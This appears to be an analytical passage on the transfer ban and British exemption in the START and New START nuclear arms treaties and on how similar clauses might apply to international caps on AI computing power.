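The ban came to cover a somewhat narrower range of weapons. It applied to arms "subject to this Treaty", and New START made it easier than START had to remove some weapons from that category. Once the United States had converted the last nuclear-equipped bomber of a type to conventional weapons, the treaty no longer covered that type. The Obama administration expected to finish converting its B-1B bombers soon after New START took effect. After that, Article XIII would no longer have stopped the United States from selling a B-1B to an ally, including Britain.

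A type of missile was no longer subject to New START once its owner had eliminated or converted all the launchers meant for it, even if some missiles were still in storage. The ban in Article XIII then stopped applying to that type, though other rules on missile exports still did. The Peacekeeper, a large land-based American missile, was due to leave the treaty when the United States had eliminated or converted the missile's remaining silos. Under START, such missiles had stayed within the treaty until their owner made them unusable, according to *START I -- Article by Article Legal Analysis*.

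New START also changed the ceilings on American and Russian forces, which affected how much Britain's force mattered. It limited each side to 1,550 warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers. It counted every deployed bomber as one warhead, whereas START had counted a bomber equipped for long-range nuclear cruise missiles as several. For each deployed missile, it counted the warheads actually on board instead of the number attributed to that type of missile.

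| Measure of the British force | Share of START's ceiling | Share of New START's ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 64 missiles, if every launch tube is full | 4.0% of 1,600 | 9.1% of 700 |
| 160 operational warheads | 3.3% of 4,900 | 10.3% of 1,550 |

The British government disclosed the figure of 160 in 2010 as its maximum number of operational warheads. The comparison is rough, because START's ceiling of 4,900 counted attributed warheads and excluded those on bombers. Still, the exempt force had become two or three times as large relative to the ceilings, though Britain had added no warheads. Russia nevertheless accepted the exemption with much less argument than the Soviet Union had.

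One reason may be that the new counting rule removed the old Soviet worry about British tests with extra warheads, since New START counted the warheads actually on a missile instead of a number assigned to it. If the United States put twelve warheads on a missile, it had to count twelve, and Russian inspectors could check. A British test could still show that the missile could carry a heavier load, which would be useful to the United States in a crisis, but it no longer gave the United States an advantage under the treaty's rules.

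### What the American government told the Senate

The Senate had to approve both treaties, and the executive branch sent it a detailed commentary on each. Senators had the START commentary before they approved that treaty in October 1992, and it covered Britain in unusual detail. The Federation of American Scientists' copy cites paragraph 8 for the notices and sets out the assurances that American negotiators had given about Trident tests. A companion document included the Soviet reply of July 1991, which paraphrased the pattern more narrowly and warned about withdrawal.

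The government's 2010 discussion of the clause was shorter and more one-sided. *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents* names Britain as the only country with which the United States had a qualifying pattern. It reports that Russia acknowledged this during the negotiations and understood the pattern as the two sides had described it in the START talks. It summarises the American statement of 1991 but not the Soviet reply.

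A senator who relied on this passage would not have learned of the Soviet paraphrase or warning. Omitting them makes the Russian position look closer to the American one than the 1991 record supports. If Russia understood the pattern "as it was described" in 1991, it could also point to its own description.

The American analysis goes further than the 1991 statement. It describes the pattern as broader than any current sale or agreement, and says the United States had always taken it to mean maintaining an independent British deterrent rather than any specific weapon. It also refers to the Trident II sale in the past tense, as something the pattern "then included", which fits the American view that the weapons could change while the pattern continued.

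New START came with three non-binding unilateral statements. They concerned missile defence and the older Trident I missile, so no document attached to the treaty renewed the Soviet warning about Britain. Russia lost little by this, because it could still withdraw and now had to give only three months' notice.

Senators who suspected hidden concessions were thinking mainly of missile defence. According to The Moscow Times' *U.S. Denies Secret Russian Deal on New START*, Rose Gottemoeller, the chief American negotiator, told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that there had been "no backroom deals" on missile defence "nor on any other issue". Less than two months after the Senate approved the treaty in December 2010, a newspaper claimed to have found a backroom deal.

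### The serial-number dispute of February 2011

On 4 February 2011, the day before New START entered into force, the Daily Telegraph reported that the United States had secretly agreed to give Russia sensitive information about Britain's nuclear deterrent. The story, *WikiLeaks cables* (Moore, Rayner and Hope, 2011), drew on leaked American cables. It claimed that Washington had asked London in 2009 for permission to give Moscow detailed performance data on British missiles. London refused, but the Americans agreed to hand over the serial numbers of the Tridents they transferred to Britain. The story also claimed that information about Britain's force had been crucial to winning Russian support for the treaty.

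State Department spokesman P.J. Crowley called the story "bunk" in an email printed in TIME's *Did Obama Sellout Britain To Russia On Sub Nukes?*. He wrote that the United States had agreed in 1991 to notify Moscow of transfers to Britain and had "simply carried forward and updated" the procedure. He added that there was no secret agreement and no harm to the independence of the British deterrent.

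The White House and British officials supported his account, according to an ABC News report quoted in Media Matters' *Right-Wing Media Falsely Claim Obama “Betrayed” Britain By Complying With Treaty Language* (2011). The British confirmation was weaker than this suggests. Mataconis's *British Government Backs State Dept. On Nuke Secrets Story* quotes a description of the source as a knowledgeable person in the British government who spoke anonymously because the government did not comment on WikiLeaks.

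The treaty texts show that each side was partly right. Paragraph 8 of START's notification rules did require notices of transfers, as Crowley said, but the notices had to give only the number, type, date and place. New START's Annex on Notifications, in the U.S. Defense Department's copy, has a standard form for these notices with a space for each item's unique identifier. The serial numbers were therefore new, and Crowley's word "updated" referred to them.

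Crowley also described the old rule too broadly. He wrote that START required notices about the maintenance or modernisation of British missiles, but paragraph 8 mentions only transfers. When a missile went back to Kings Bay for maintenance, the United States would have had to report the transfer, but not the work its technicians then did on it.

The Telegraph's claim of secrecy is wrong, because the annex was part of the treaty package that the administration sent to the Senate in 2010. Anyone who read the form for transfers to a third State could have worked out that it would apply to Britain, the only country with an exempt pattern. The reporters also wrote that Obama would sign the deal the following week, but he had signed the treaty ten months earlier.

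The newspaper's suggested motive is also doubtful. At the Geneva meeting in October 2009, it was the Americans who pressed for unique identifiers, because they wanted to keep track of Russia's mobile missiles. Ries called the identifiers critical for verification. Kuznetsov asked why the treaty text should mention them and insisted that Russia wanted the same rules for every land-based missile, not special ones for mobile launchers.

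New START required identifiers for all long-range missiles and heavy bombers on both sides, so the most likely explanation for the British serial numbers is that they came under this general rule. Washington wanted to identify Russian missiles individually and accepted the same treatment for its own, including those it passed to Britain. One cable about one meeting cannot rule out a separate bargain over Britain, and the Telegraph claimed to have seen other cables, but the known American demand is enough to explain the outcome. The only evidence for the alleged request for performance data is the newspaper's account, according to which Britain refused.

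There was also a good reason to apply the general rule to Britain. Under START, the United States could have reported moving 20 missiles to Britain, hidden them instead, and later loaded them onto American submarines. Russian inspectors would have had no way to recognise them. With serial numbers, an inspector who found one of these missiles at an American base could ask when it had come back.

Malcolm Chalmers, a defence analyst quoted in the Telegraph, thought the change was significant. He said Britain had announced how many missiles it possessed but the Russians had no way to verify this, and the identifiers would give them another data point. He overstated the novelty, because the START notices had already let Russia keep a running total, but he was right that identifiers reveal more than totals do.

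Suppose one British submarine had loaded 16 missiles in May, a second had loaded 16 in September, and eight missiles had come back in December. Moscow would have known from the START notices that Britain still held 24. Serial numbers would also have shown which batch the eight came from. If all eight came from the May batch, and Russian satellites had seen which submarine was at Kings Bay that month, Moscow could have guessed that this submarine now carried only eight, unless Britain had moved missiles between submarines at home.

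That is a real but modest loss of secrecy for a country that relies on uncertainty to make its small force look less predictable. The serial numbers did not show where a submarine was on patrol, how many warheads it carried or how well its missiles worked.

Article VII of New START bars the American and Russian governments from publishing missiles' unique identifiers unless they agree to do so in the treaty's commission. Members of the British parliament therefore could not follow individual missiles in and out of British service, as Russian officials could.

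## British modernisation, Russian complaints and the end of New START, 2011 to 2026

While New START was in force, Britain received refurbished Trident missiles, began building new submarines to carry them and started work on a new warhead, all with American help. Article XIII exempted the pattern of cooperation that existed in April 2010, so on a strict reading this work might have gone beyond the exemption. But the transfer ban covered only complete strategic arms, and much of the new help consisted of parts, designs and advice.

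### Four changes to the British force

| Change | American contribution | Transfer of a limited arm? |
|---|---|---|
| Life-extended Trident II | Complete missiles from the shared pool | Yes, but exempt |
| Dreadnought submarines | Joint design of the missile compartment, some parts | Probably not |
| New British warhead | Cooperation on the W93 warhead and Mk7 reentry body | No |
| Higher warhead ceiling (2021) | None required | No |

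The U.S. Navy began deploying a life-extended Trident II in 2017. It has new guidance and electronics but the same dimensions as the original, so there was no reason to classify it as a new type under New START. British submarines draw missiles from the same pool, so they receive the life-extended version too. Each loading transferred a complete SLBM to Britain, which the exception allowed even if it covers only the U.S.-British relationship as it stood when the treaty was signed.

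Under the 1991 treaty, it was hard to say whether the United States could sell Britain a successor to Trident II. In December 2006 Tony Blair and George W. Bush exchanged letters about the future of the British force. Bush invited Britain to take part in any programme to replace the missile, and wrote that the replacement should be compatible with the launch system on British submarines, or capable of being made so. This assurance was more than three years old when Obama and Medvedev signed New START. The new treaty's exemption covered patterns of cooperation "including obligations", so even if it applied only to cooperation that existed at signature, it could have allowed the United States to sell Britain a new missile.

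Moscow could have replied that START was still in force in 2006 and that, on the frozen reading, Bush had no right to make such a promise. Neither side had to settle the point, because the U.S. Navy chose to plan a second life extension, which would keep Trident II in service into the 2080s.

Britain will replace its Vanguard submarines with four Dreadnought-class submarines from the early 2030s. The American equivalent is the Columbia class. The two navies designed a common missile compartment for both classes. It is built in blocks of four launch tubes, with three blocks in a Dreadnought and four in a Columbia.

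A launch tube is closer than a drawing to the weapons that New START limited. The treaty capped launchers as well as missiles, and Johnson's *Sealing Pandora's Box* gives the ceiling as 800 launchers and heavy bombers on each side, deployed or not. But the treaty counted a submarine's tubes only after the submarine first entered the water, so a tube on its way to a British shipyard was probably still a component. If Moscow had argued that a finished tube was a launcher wherever it was, Washington could have relied on the exemption, because joint work on the compartment had begun by 2008.

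The new submarines will also lower the maximum size of the British force:

4 submarines × 12 missiles × 8 attributed warheads = 384 warheads

The equivalent figure for the Vanguard fleet is 512. The 48 missiles would have been 6.9% of New START's limit of 700, compared with 9.1% for the Vanguards' 64.

Cooperation on warheads has gone further. The United States is developing a new submarine warhead, the W93, to fit a new reentry body, the Mk7. A reentry body is the cone-shaped shell that protects a warhead as it falls through the atmosphere. Britain is designing its own replacement warhead, Astraea, for the Mk7 too. In 2020 Ben Wallace, then British defence secretary, wrote to members of the U.S. Congress urging them to fund the W93 and telling them that the American programme was critical to the British one.

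The letter is good evidence that Britain depends on the United States, but that dependence did not violate New START. The treaty counted a warhead only when it was on a deployed missile, and an empty shell in a factory was not a strategic offensive arm. Britain will assemble its Astraea warhead itself. The exchange of warhead designs dates from a 1958 agreement, which the two governments extended indefinitely in 2024.

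In March 2021 the British government raised the ceiling on its stockpile to 260 warheads, having previously planned to reduce it to 180 by the mid-2020s. It also stopped publishing the number of its operational warheads and deployed missiles. The difference of 80 warheads is about 5% of New START's limit of 1,550, although that limit excluded warheads in storage.

Article XIII did not apply to this increase, because Britain makes its own warheads and was not a party to the treaty. Britain also did not need more missiles to carry them. If it spread all 260 warheads evenly across 48 missiles, each would carry five or six, and a Trident II can carry at least eight. A ban on transferring missiles therefore does not stop an ally from putting more warheads on the missiles it already has.

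In June 2025 Britain announced that it would buy at least 12 F-35A fighters and join NATO's nuclear mission, in which allied aircraft can carry American bombs that stay in American custody. The plan widened British nuclear cooperation with the United States, but New START limited neither the bombs nor the F-35A, whose range is too short for it to count as a heavy bomber.

### What Russia said when it suspended New START

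Russia asked for limits on British and French forces well before the British increase. In 2013 Obama proposed cutting American and Russian deployed strategic warheads by up to a third below New START's limits. Russian officials answered that further cuts would have to involve other nuclear states, including Britain and France, according to *Beyond the Bilateral* (Zubenko, 2025). They repeated this after the New START ceilings took effect in 2018. In the summer of 2021, Moscow wanted wider talks to include Britain and France, while Washington wanted them to include China, according to *Russia touts Britain, France for wider nuclear talks* (Kiselyova and Balmforth, 2021).

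The United States and Russia stopped New START inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic and could not agree on how to resume them. In January 2023 the U.S. State Department found that Russia was breaking the treaty by refusing to allow inspections or to reschedule a meeting of the treaty's commission.

The Russian Foreign Ministry replied on 8 February with *Foreign Ministry statement regarding the Treaty on Measures for the Further Reduction* (2023). It complained about American missile defences, travel restrictions on Russian inspectors and Western support for Ukraine, and accused the United States of wrongly leaving more than 100 strategic arms out of the count by renaming or converting them. The statement did not mention British or French forces.

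On 21 February 2023, Vladimir Putin announced that Russia was suspending its participation in New START. He said that before Russia returned to discussing the treaty, it needed to understand how to take into account French and British strategic arsenals, "that is, the combined strike potential" of NATO. Ekimenko (2023) quoted him in *From New START Freeze to Reasons for Ukraine Op*, written for the Russian state agency Sputnik. Bugos (2023), in *Russia Suspends New START*, reads the speech as making Russia's return conditional on the United States ending its support for Ukraine and bringing Britain and France into arms control talks.

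The foreign ministry gave fuller reasons the same day, in a statement that Seawaves reproduced. The ministry described the American, British and French arsenals as "a single whole". It cited as evidence a recent statement in which all the NATO countries had backed the American position on New START. The ministry argued that Britain and France had thereby confirmed that they were involved in the treaty's affairs.

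That argument is weak because a government does not take on a treaty's limits by supporting an ally's complaint about it. The description also fits Britain much better than France. Britain assigns its submarines to NATO and arms them with American missiles, whereas France builds its own missiles and does not belong to NATO's Nuclear Planning Group.

Neither ministry statement cites Article XIII or accuses the United States of an unlawful transfer. The ministry did accuse Washington of a "material breach", which can justify suspension under treaty law, but it was referring to the alleged miscounting of American arms. It also claimed a fundamental change of circumstances. Johnson notes that the treaty provided for withdrawal but not suspension, and that the United States considered the suspension illegal.

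If Russia had thought that American help to Britain broke the transfer ban, this was the obvious time to say so, because a specific violation would have strengthened its legal case. Russia's silence suggests that it either accepted that the exemption covered the help or did not expect to win the argument. Russia could not have used the ban against France, because the United States was not supplying French missiles. Putin was making a wider political demand that future talks count all the nuclear weapons NATO members might use against Russia.

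Some Russians doubted that he expected to get it. Evgeny Buzhinsky, a retired general who chairs the executive board of the PIR Center, a Moscow research institute, wrote the next day that the condition amounted to leaving the treaty, though he expected Russia to respect its limits (Buzhinsky 2023). Zubenko concludes that Moscow has often raised the issue of British and French forces as a bargaining tool rather than as a realistic objective, and that its officials have rarely explained how a wider agreement would work.

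### How the three Western governments replied

Antony Blinken, the American secretary of state, called the suspension "deeply unfortunate and irresponsible". He said that Washington remained ready to discuss strategic arms limits with Russia at any time, regardless of other events. In Bugos's account, he did not address the demand about allies.

France was just as brief. On 22 February 2023 a journalist asked whether it would join Russia and the United States in a new treaty as an equal partner. In *New Start Treaty* (2023), the French Foreign Ministry referred the journalist to its statement of the previous day. The ministry explained its position a little more in *Expiry of the New START Treaty* (2026). It supported strategic arms control between the nuclear states "with the largest nuclear arsenals", and said France would keep discussing doctrines and ways to reduce risk with the other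 permanent members of the UN Security Council.

Britain's position is similar. The European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility* says both countries have been reluctant to enter arms control talks outside that group of five, mainly because their arsenals are small. In 1988, British ministers argued that START was a matter for the two superpowers. The argument from size leaves more room for change than the 1988 argument, because it gets weaker if the superpowers disarm or the smaller forces grow.

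### What lapsed on 5 February 2026

New START allowed only one extension, which the two governments used in 2021. It therefore expired on 5 February 2026, along with its transfer ban and the British exemption.

Little changed for Britain in practice. The Polaris Sales Agreement continued, and the United States no longer needed an exemption because the ban had ended. But Britain and the United States lost the written Russian acknowledgement of their cooperation. Russian negotiators had renewed the exemption in 2010 almost without argument, whereas in a new treaty they could ask for something in return, such as limits on the British force.

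In June 2023 the United States stopped notifying Russia of the status and location of US missiles, in response to Russia's suspension of New START. From then on, Russia presumably received no serial numbers when Trident missiles from the shared pool went to Britain or came back.

Informal restraint has not replaced the treaty. In September 2025 Putin offered to keep to its central limits for another year if the United States did the same. Trump called this a good idea, but his government never formally answered (Liang 2026, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*). On 11 February 2026 the Russian foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, said that Russia would respect the limits as long as the United States did not exceed them.

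These promises concern the number of weapons each side deploys and don't mention the transfer ban. Amy Woolf points out in *Beyond New START*, a commentary for the British defence institute RUSI, that Putin did not offer to resume data exchanges or notices either. Russia had made a similar choice in 2023, when it suspended the treaty but promised to respect the numerical limits and keep giving notice of missile launches. By its own account, Russia may therefore have been free of Article XIII three years before the treaty expired. The United States would have disagreed, because it considered the suspension invalid.

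This leaves a ceiling on strategic arms without a ban on transferring them, the problem that START had tried to avoid. If the United States stayed at 1,550 deployed warheads and sold Trident missiles to France, it would still be within the limits that Lavrov described. Russia could abandon its moratorium in protest, but it could not show that the United States had broken a promise.

### What still restrains a transfer

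The rules that remain treat missiles and warheads separately.

The main international restraint on missile exports is the Missile Technology Control Regime, a set of guidelines that the United States, Britain and five other countries adopted in 1987. Russia joined in 1995. The strictest guidelines cover any missile that can carry 500 kilograms at least 300 kilometres, thresholds that Trident II far exceeds. Members should refuse to export such missiles except on rare occasions, and then only with binding assurances from the buyer about their use.

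But the regime is not a treaty, and each member decides on its own exports without a veto from the others. The United States began supplying Trident II to Britain in the 1990s, after the regime was set up, so the guidelines leave room for sales to a close ally that already has nuclear weapons. France, also a member, could make the same argument.

National export law is binding, but it lets a government approve a sale as well as block one. The U.S. president would need to authorise the transfer of a missile and, for a large sale, notify Congress. Congress could pass a law to stop it, but would probably have to override the president's veto. Moscow has no part in this process, whereas under New START it could raise a suspected transfer in the treaty's commission.

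The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which Johnson lists among the agreements that outlast New START, sets a much firmer rule on transferring warheads. It bars the United States from giving a complete warhead even to Britain. It also bars nuclear states from helping countries without nuclear weapons to make them, but it does not prohibit American help with Astraea, because Britain already had nuclear weapons when the treaty was drawn up.

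In February 2026, Russia's foreign intelligence service claimed that Britain and France planned to arm Ukraine with a nuclear weapon, and a foreign ministry spokeswoman added that the plans might include delivery systems. Britain, France and Ukraine denied it. The French defence ministry said that France always honoured its NPT commitments, according to the Arms Control Association, an American research group. Those commitments were relevant to the claim about warheads but not the one about delivery systems, because the NPT does not cover missiles. New START had never bound Britain or France.

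| Transfer | Before 5 February 2026 | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Trident II without warheads to Britain | Exempt from New START's ban | No treaty ban; export law and guidelines |
| Trident II without warheads to France | Banned by New START | No treaty ban; export law and guidelines |
| A complete warhead to Britain or France | Banned by the NPT | Banned by the NPT |
| A Russian long-range missile to North Korea | Banned by New START and the UN | Banned by the UN |

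The last row depends on Security Council resolutions against North Korea's missile programme, which still bind Russia. Another resolution, adopted in 2004, forbids states to help terrorists and other private groups acquire nuclear weapons or the means to deliver them. It covers the Osama bin Laden example that the Russian delegation raised in 2009. No comparable rule prohibits selling missiles to an ordinary ally.

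### Proposals for allied forces

The day after New START expired, Thomas DiNanno, the American under secretary of state for arms control, called for talks covering all Russian nuclear weapons and China's growing arsenal (DiNanno 2026, in *Note verbale dated 6 February 2026 from the United States Delegation*). His speech did not mention British or French forces, or transfers. Such an agreement would in effect leave out Britain and France, as New START had, though DiNanno did not propose an exemption.

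China's disarmament ambassador replied the same day that his country would not take part at this stage. The European Conservative's *Lavrov* reported Russia's response that if China joined, Britain and France should too. American officials met Russian and Chinese teams separately in Washington and Geneva that month. One of the American officials said that the United States had also spoken with Britain and France several times, according to Arab News' *US meeting Russia, China teams in Geneva on nuclear issue*.

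Moscow has been inconsistent about when Britain and France should join nuclear arms talks. In September 2025 the Kremlin spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, said that Russia and the United States should talk first and that British and French arsenals would have to be included eventually, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Kremlin says UK, French arsenals must join nuclear disarmament talks* (2025). On 20 October 2026 he said that Russia could not ignore those arsenals in future talks with Washington, according to VietNamNet's *Nga cảnh báo về khoảng trống nguy hiểm trong kiểm soát*. The same article reported that President Emmanuel Macron had that year announced a larger French arsenal, said that France would stop publishing its size, and proposed that French nuclear weapons could be deployed to other European countries.

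Trump, Putin and the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. Their joint declaration promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks but set no limits on weapons and did not call for Britain and France to take part. Russia had made British and French participation a condition of China's, but joined the three-way statement without it. The declaration committed Russia to so little that Moscow could still insist on the condition in talks about limits.

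Two weeks later Alexei Meshkov, a Russian senator and former ambassador to France, said that if reductions ever resumed, it would be essential to add up the total Western arsenal (Aleshin, 2026, *В Совете Федерации указали на рост ядерных арсеналов Франции и Британии*). This was his opinion rather than a government proposal. He also claimed that British and French arsenals had grown while Russia and the United States were cutting theirs. That is misleading, because the British and French arsenals were both much smaller in 2020 than at the end of the Cold War, and the increases are recent.

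Meshkov gave no figures. Suppose that a new treaty kept the ceiling of 1,550 but applied it to the United States, Britain and France together. Britain has about 225 warheads and France had about 290 before its planned increase:

1,550 − 225 − 290 = 1,035 warheads left for the United States

The American allowance would fall by a third. This estimate is rough, because the British and French figures include stored warheads, but it shows why Washington would resist. In February DiNanno had said that the end of New START left the United States free to expand its forces. The three governments would also have to agree on how to divide the total, and Britain and France would have to disclose numbers they have decided to keep secret.

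The Soviet Union had dealt with British and French forces more simply in the SALT II and START talks. Zubenko writes that it took them into account when it calculated the ceilings it could accept for itself and the United States. Neither Britain nor France had to sign or disclose anything. This method works less well as ceilings fall, and Zubenko reports that Russia now thinks further cuts with the United States alone would weaken its deterrent.

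A separate limit for each country would avoid both the joint total and the exemption. The European Council on Foreign Relations describes a voluntary limit of 700 deployed missiles and bombers each for the United States, Russia and China, the same number as in New START, and suggests that Britain and France might join. It expects both to find this politically acceptable because the limit would not meaningfully constrain them. But it would do little to meet the Russian demand, since Britain could deploy more than ten times as many missiles as its submarines can hold and still comply.

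## Applying such clauses to limits on AI computing power

A compute cap would be an agreed limit on the AI computing power a state or company may hold or use. Such caps have been proposed, but as of December 2026 no two states have agreed to one. A country under a cap could evade it by moving chips to an ally, much as the United States could have evaded START's ceilings by selling missiles without limit. But chips are far easier than missiles to resell, share and use remotely.

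### What governments and researchers have proposed

Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the two countries agreed in September 2026 to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which was due to meet by November. Experts interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* thought the talks might produce a way for the two governments to notify each other of dangerous AI incidents, but did not expect comprehensive rules. After the Shenzhen summit in November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement from the talks includes this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

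A cap would go much further, and it has little support in Washington. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, proposed in September that the industry slow its most advanced work. Trump rejected a slowdown within days, saying America had to stay ahead of China. Amodei conceded that a verifiable limit between the two countries might not be achievable, according to *The case for an AI speed limit collapsed in a weekend* (Hsiao, 2026).

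Researchers have written the detailed proposals. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) is a draft treaty for a worldwide halt to dangerous AI development. It borrows principles from the NPT, the Chemical Weapons Convention and an earlier proposal for an AI treaty. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a Secure Chips Agreement, whose members would export large quantities of the best AI chips only to states that had met the safeguards of a new international agency. This would restrict who can receive chips, but would not by itself limit how many the exporting countries keep.

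*How to Catch a GPU* (2026) examines how inspectors could verify agreements that limit AI computing power. It describes a compute threshold as the amount of computing power above which a violation becomes possible. Negotiators could express the threshold as a total number of calculations or as a number of calculations per second. The paper covers only technical feasibility, not legal or sovereignty problems, so it does not consider whether allies should be exempt.

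### The rules on transfers in MIRI's draft

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that works on the risks of advanced AI, has produced the fullest text on transfers. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a complete draft agreement led by the United States and China. The aim is to stop anyone from building superintelligence, AI that is much smarter than humans at every cognitive task, until it is safe to do so.

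The draft would limit training, the process that creates an AI model, instead of capping each country's number of chips. It would ban any training run of more than 10²⁴ FLOP (floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of AI computing). Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval from American and Chinese inspectors. To make these limits enforceable, any group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s would have to be kept in a declared and monitored facility. The H100 is an Nvidia chip used as a unit for comparing others, and 16 cost about $500,000 in 2025.

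Parties would have to give an international technical body at least 14 days' notice before moving AI chips, even within their own borders, and could not move them without its approval. START was much less demanding, since the United States had to give notice only after it had transferred a missile to Britain. The body would normally approve chip sales between parties and refuse sales to states outside the agreement or to companies and other organisations in those states.

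The draft is stricter about machines for making chips. Even a sale between parties would need the consent of both the United States and China, because a country could join, build up a chip industry and then leave. START's ban covered complete missiles and bombers but not the means of making them.

The draft agreement has no exemption for existing supplier relationships. It is meant to bring allies in as members instead. If the United States sent chips to Japan and both were parties, the same training limits and inspectors would apply in both countries, so the transfer would not help anyone evade the agreement. Japan would normally get no chips if it stayed out.

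Non-parties could still rent chips located in a member country. Those chips would remain monitored, so a customer abroad could not lawfully use them for a banned training run. Scher and colleagues say members could also forbid such rentals if necessary.

A country could leave the agreement if extraordinary events had jeopardised its supreme interests, which is almost the same condition as in START. But it would have to give twelve months' notice, twice as long as START required. It would also have to remove or disable its large chip clusters before leaving, whereas a country leaving START would have kept its missiles.

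Scher and colleagues cite START I as a precedent for numerical limits, data exchanges, inspections and the sharing of measurements from missile tests. Their precedents for rules on transfers are the NPT, the Chemical Weapons Convention, Cold War export controls against the communist countries, the Nuclear Suppliers Group and recent American controls on chips. These do not include START's transfer ban or its British exemption, so the comparison below between START's clause and a cap on chips is this report's own analysis.

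### Four ways to give an ally computing power

Transferring a missile usually means that one navy hands it to another. A chip's owner, location and user can each change separately, so a compute cap would need a more careful definition of "transfer".

| Arrangement | What changes | Would a ban worded like START's cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Sale to an allied government | Owner, and usually location and user | Yes |
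| Relocation to an allied country under the same owner | Location only | No, without a separate rule on basing |
| Lease to an allied government that takes possession | Location and user | Probably |
| Remote access through the cloud | User only | Probably not |

START's drafters had the case in the first row in mind. Even here the buyer matters, because START banned transfers to "third States" and most AI chips belong to companies. That wording would not cover a sale to a Japanese cloud company unless the company was acting for the Japanese government. New START's ban on transfers to "third parties" would cover it, so this change in wording, which Russian negotiators requested in 2009, would be far more useful for chips than it was for missiles.

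An American company that ships its own chips to its own data centre in Norway has not transferred them to anyone. START handled the equivalent problem with separate rules, which banned permanent bases abroad and counted each side's arms wherever they were. A compute cap that copied only the transfer ban would let companies avoid the cap by moving their own chips abroad.

A lease is harder to classify. The United States could hardly have avoided START's ban by renting missiles to France instead of selling them, since French submarines would still have carried them. By the same argument, an ally that rents chips and takes them home has received a transfer. The argument is weaker if the owner still runs the data centre and the ally only has priority use of its capacity, which in practice is close to remote access.

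Remote access to chips has no real equivalent among missiles. A researcher in Tokyo can train a model on chips in Texas without anyone moving them. A ban like START's would not cover this unless the drafters stated that providing computing power counted as a transfer.

Remote access could be worse for a cap in the other direction, where a capped state might rent chips that an ally owns and keeps on its own territory. The capped state would use more computing power than the cap allowed, but its own stock would not grow and it would have transferred nothing, so neither a ceiling on holdings nor a ban on transfers would cover the arrangement. A broad non-circumvention clause like SALT II's might, but the two sides would then have to argue about whether an ordinary cloud contract was circumvention.

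Scher and colleagues avoid much of this difficulty by limiting the training run itself. A party would promise not to conduct a prohibited run, whoever owned the chips. But inspectors would have to find out how the chips were being used, which is harder than counting them.

### How the United States has divided chips among other countries

American export controls offer some practical experience with these definitions, though they are not a compute cap because the United States imposes them on others without limiting itself.

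The most ambitious attempt was the AI diffusion rule, issued in the last days of Joe Biden's presidency and effective 13 January 2025 (Federal Register, 2025). According to Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence “Diffusion” Rulemaking*, the rule required a licence to export advanced AI chips anywhere in the world, re-export them from one foreign country to another, or transfer them within a foreign country. By covering movements after the first sale, it addressed a gap in START, which did not mention resale.

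The rule then divided countries into three groups. It exempted 18 trusted countries from its limits on chip imports and set caps for around 150 others, as Zipp (2025) explains in *The Final Countdown*. Countries under American arms embargoes, including China and Russia, could expect refusal.

BIS, the Commerce Department bureau that runs export controls, measured the caps in total processing performance (TPP), a unit that combines a chip's speed with the numerical precision of its calculations. Most countries in the middle group had an allocation of 790 million TPP for the years 2025 to 2027. One H100 is worth 15,824 TPP, so the sum is:

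790,000,000 ÷ 15,824 ≈ 49,900 H100s

That was a modest amount for one country, but if all 150 had used their full allocation, the total would have been about 7.5 million H100-equivalents. A limit on each recipient therefore does little to limit the total when there are many recipients.

The rule's limits also depended on who owned the chips. A large American cloud company could get general permission to build data centres abroad if it kept at least half of its AI computing power in the United States, at least three quarters in the United States and the trusted countries combined, and no more than 7% in any other single country. For a company with one million H100-equivalents, this meant at least 500,000 in the United States and at most 70,000 in, say, Brazil. A compute cap would probably also have to combine ownership with location.

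The rule treated remote access more lightly. According to Covington's *US Department of Commerce Establishes Export Control Framework* (2025), it added a "red flag" for cloud providers whose customers train advanced models. A red flag is a warning sign that should make a company investigate before it proceeds.

In May 2025, just before most of the rule's requirements were due to apply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and told its officials not to enforce it. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* reports that BIS said it would formalise the decision later and issue a replacement. The trusted countries' privileges depended on a regulation that the US government could abandon on its own, whereas START's exemption for Britain lasted as long as the treaty did.

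### The planned rule on remote access

American companies already need a licence to supply AI chips to businesses that are based in embargoed countries or whose owners are based there. The United States has allowed some sales to China under licence, including sales of Nvidia's H200, a successor to the H100.

In November 2026 the Commerce Department was preparing to extend these controls to remote access. Companies would need a licence to send AI chips to any data centre in the world that could provide computing power to firms from China or another embargoed country. UA.News' *US prepares AI chip licensing for foreign data centers* gives the threshold as 12 million TPP, or roughly 750 H100s. Operators would have to check who owned their customers, including those who came through a broker. Existing operators would have 90 days to get a licence.

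The plan would also require separate licences for exports to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, where the department sees a higher risk that buyers will divert chips. Chips meant for companies based in the United States would be exempt. The plan would formally rescind the diffusion rule, which had apparently remained in the regulations, unenforced, for about 18 months. Tom's Hardware's *New US export controls reportedly target Chinese access to remote AI servers* calls the plan a "cut-down AI diffusion rule".

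The case of a company called Megaspeed shows why officials want the change. According to Aleshin, they suspect it of buying thousands of Nvidia chips to supply computing power to Chinese firms. If the allegation is true, Chinese companies used American technology without importing any chips, and a rule limited to shipments to China would not have covered it.

The planned threshold of about 750 H100s is almost 50 times MIRI's limit of 16 for unmonitored clusters. It is higher because the American government wants to stop Chinese firms from building advanced models on American chips, while MIRI wants to stop anyone from training models in secret.

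### A cap of 10 million chips

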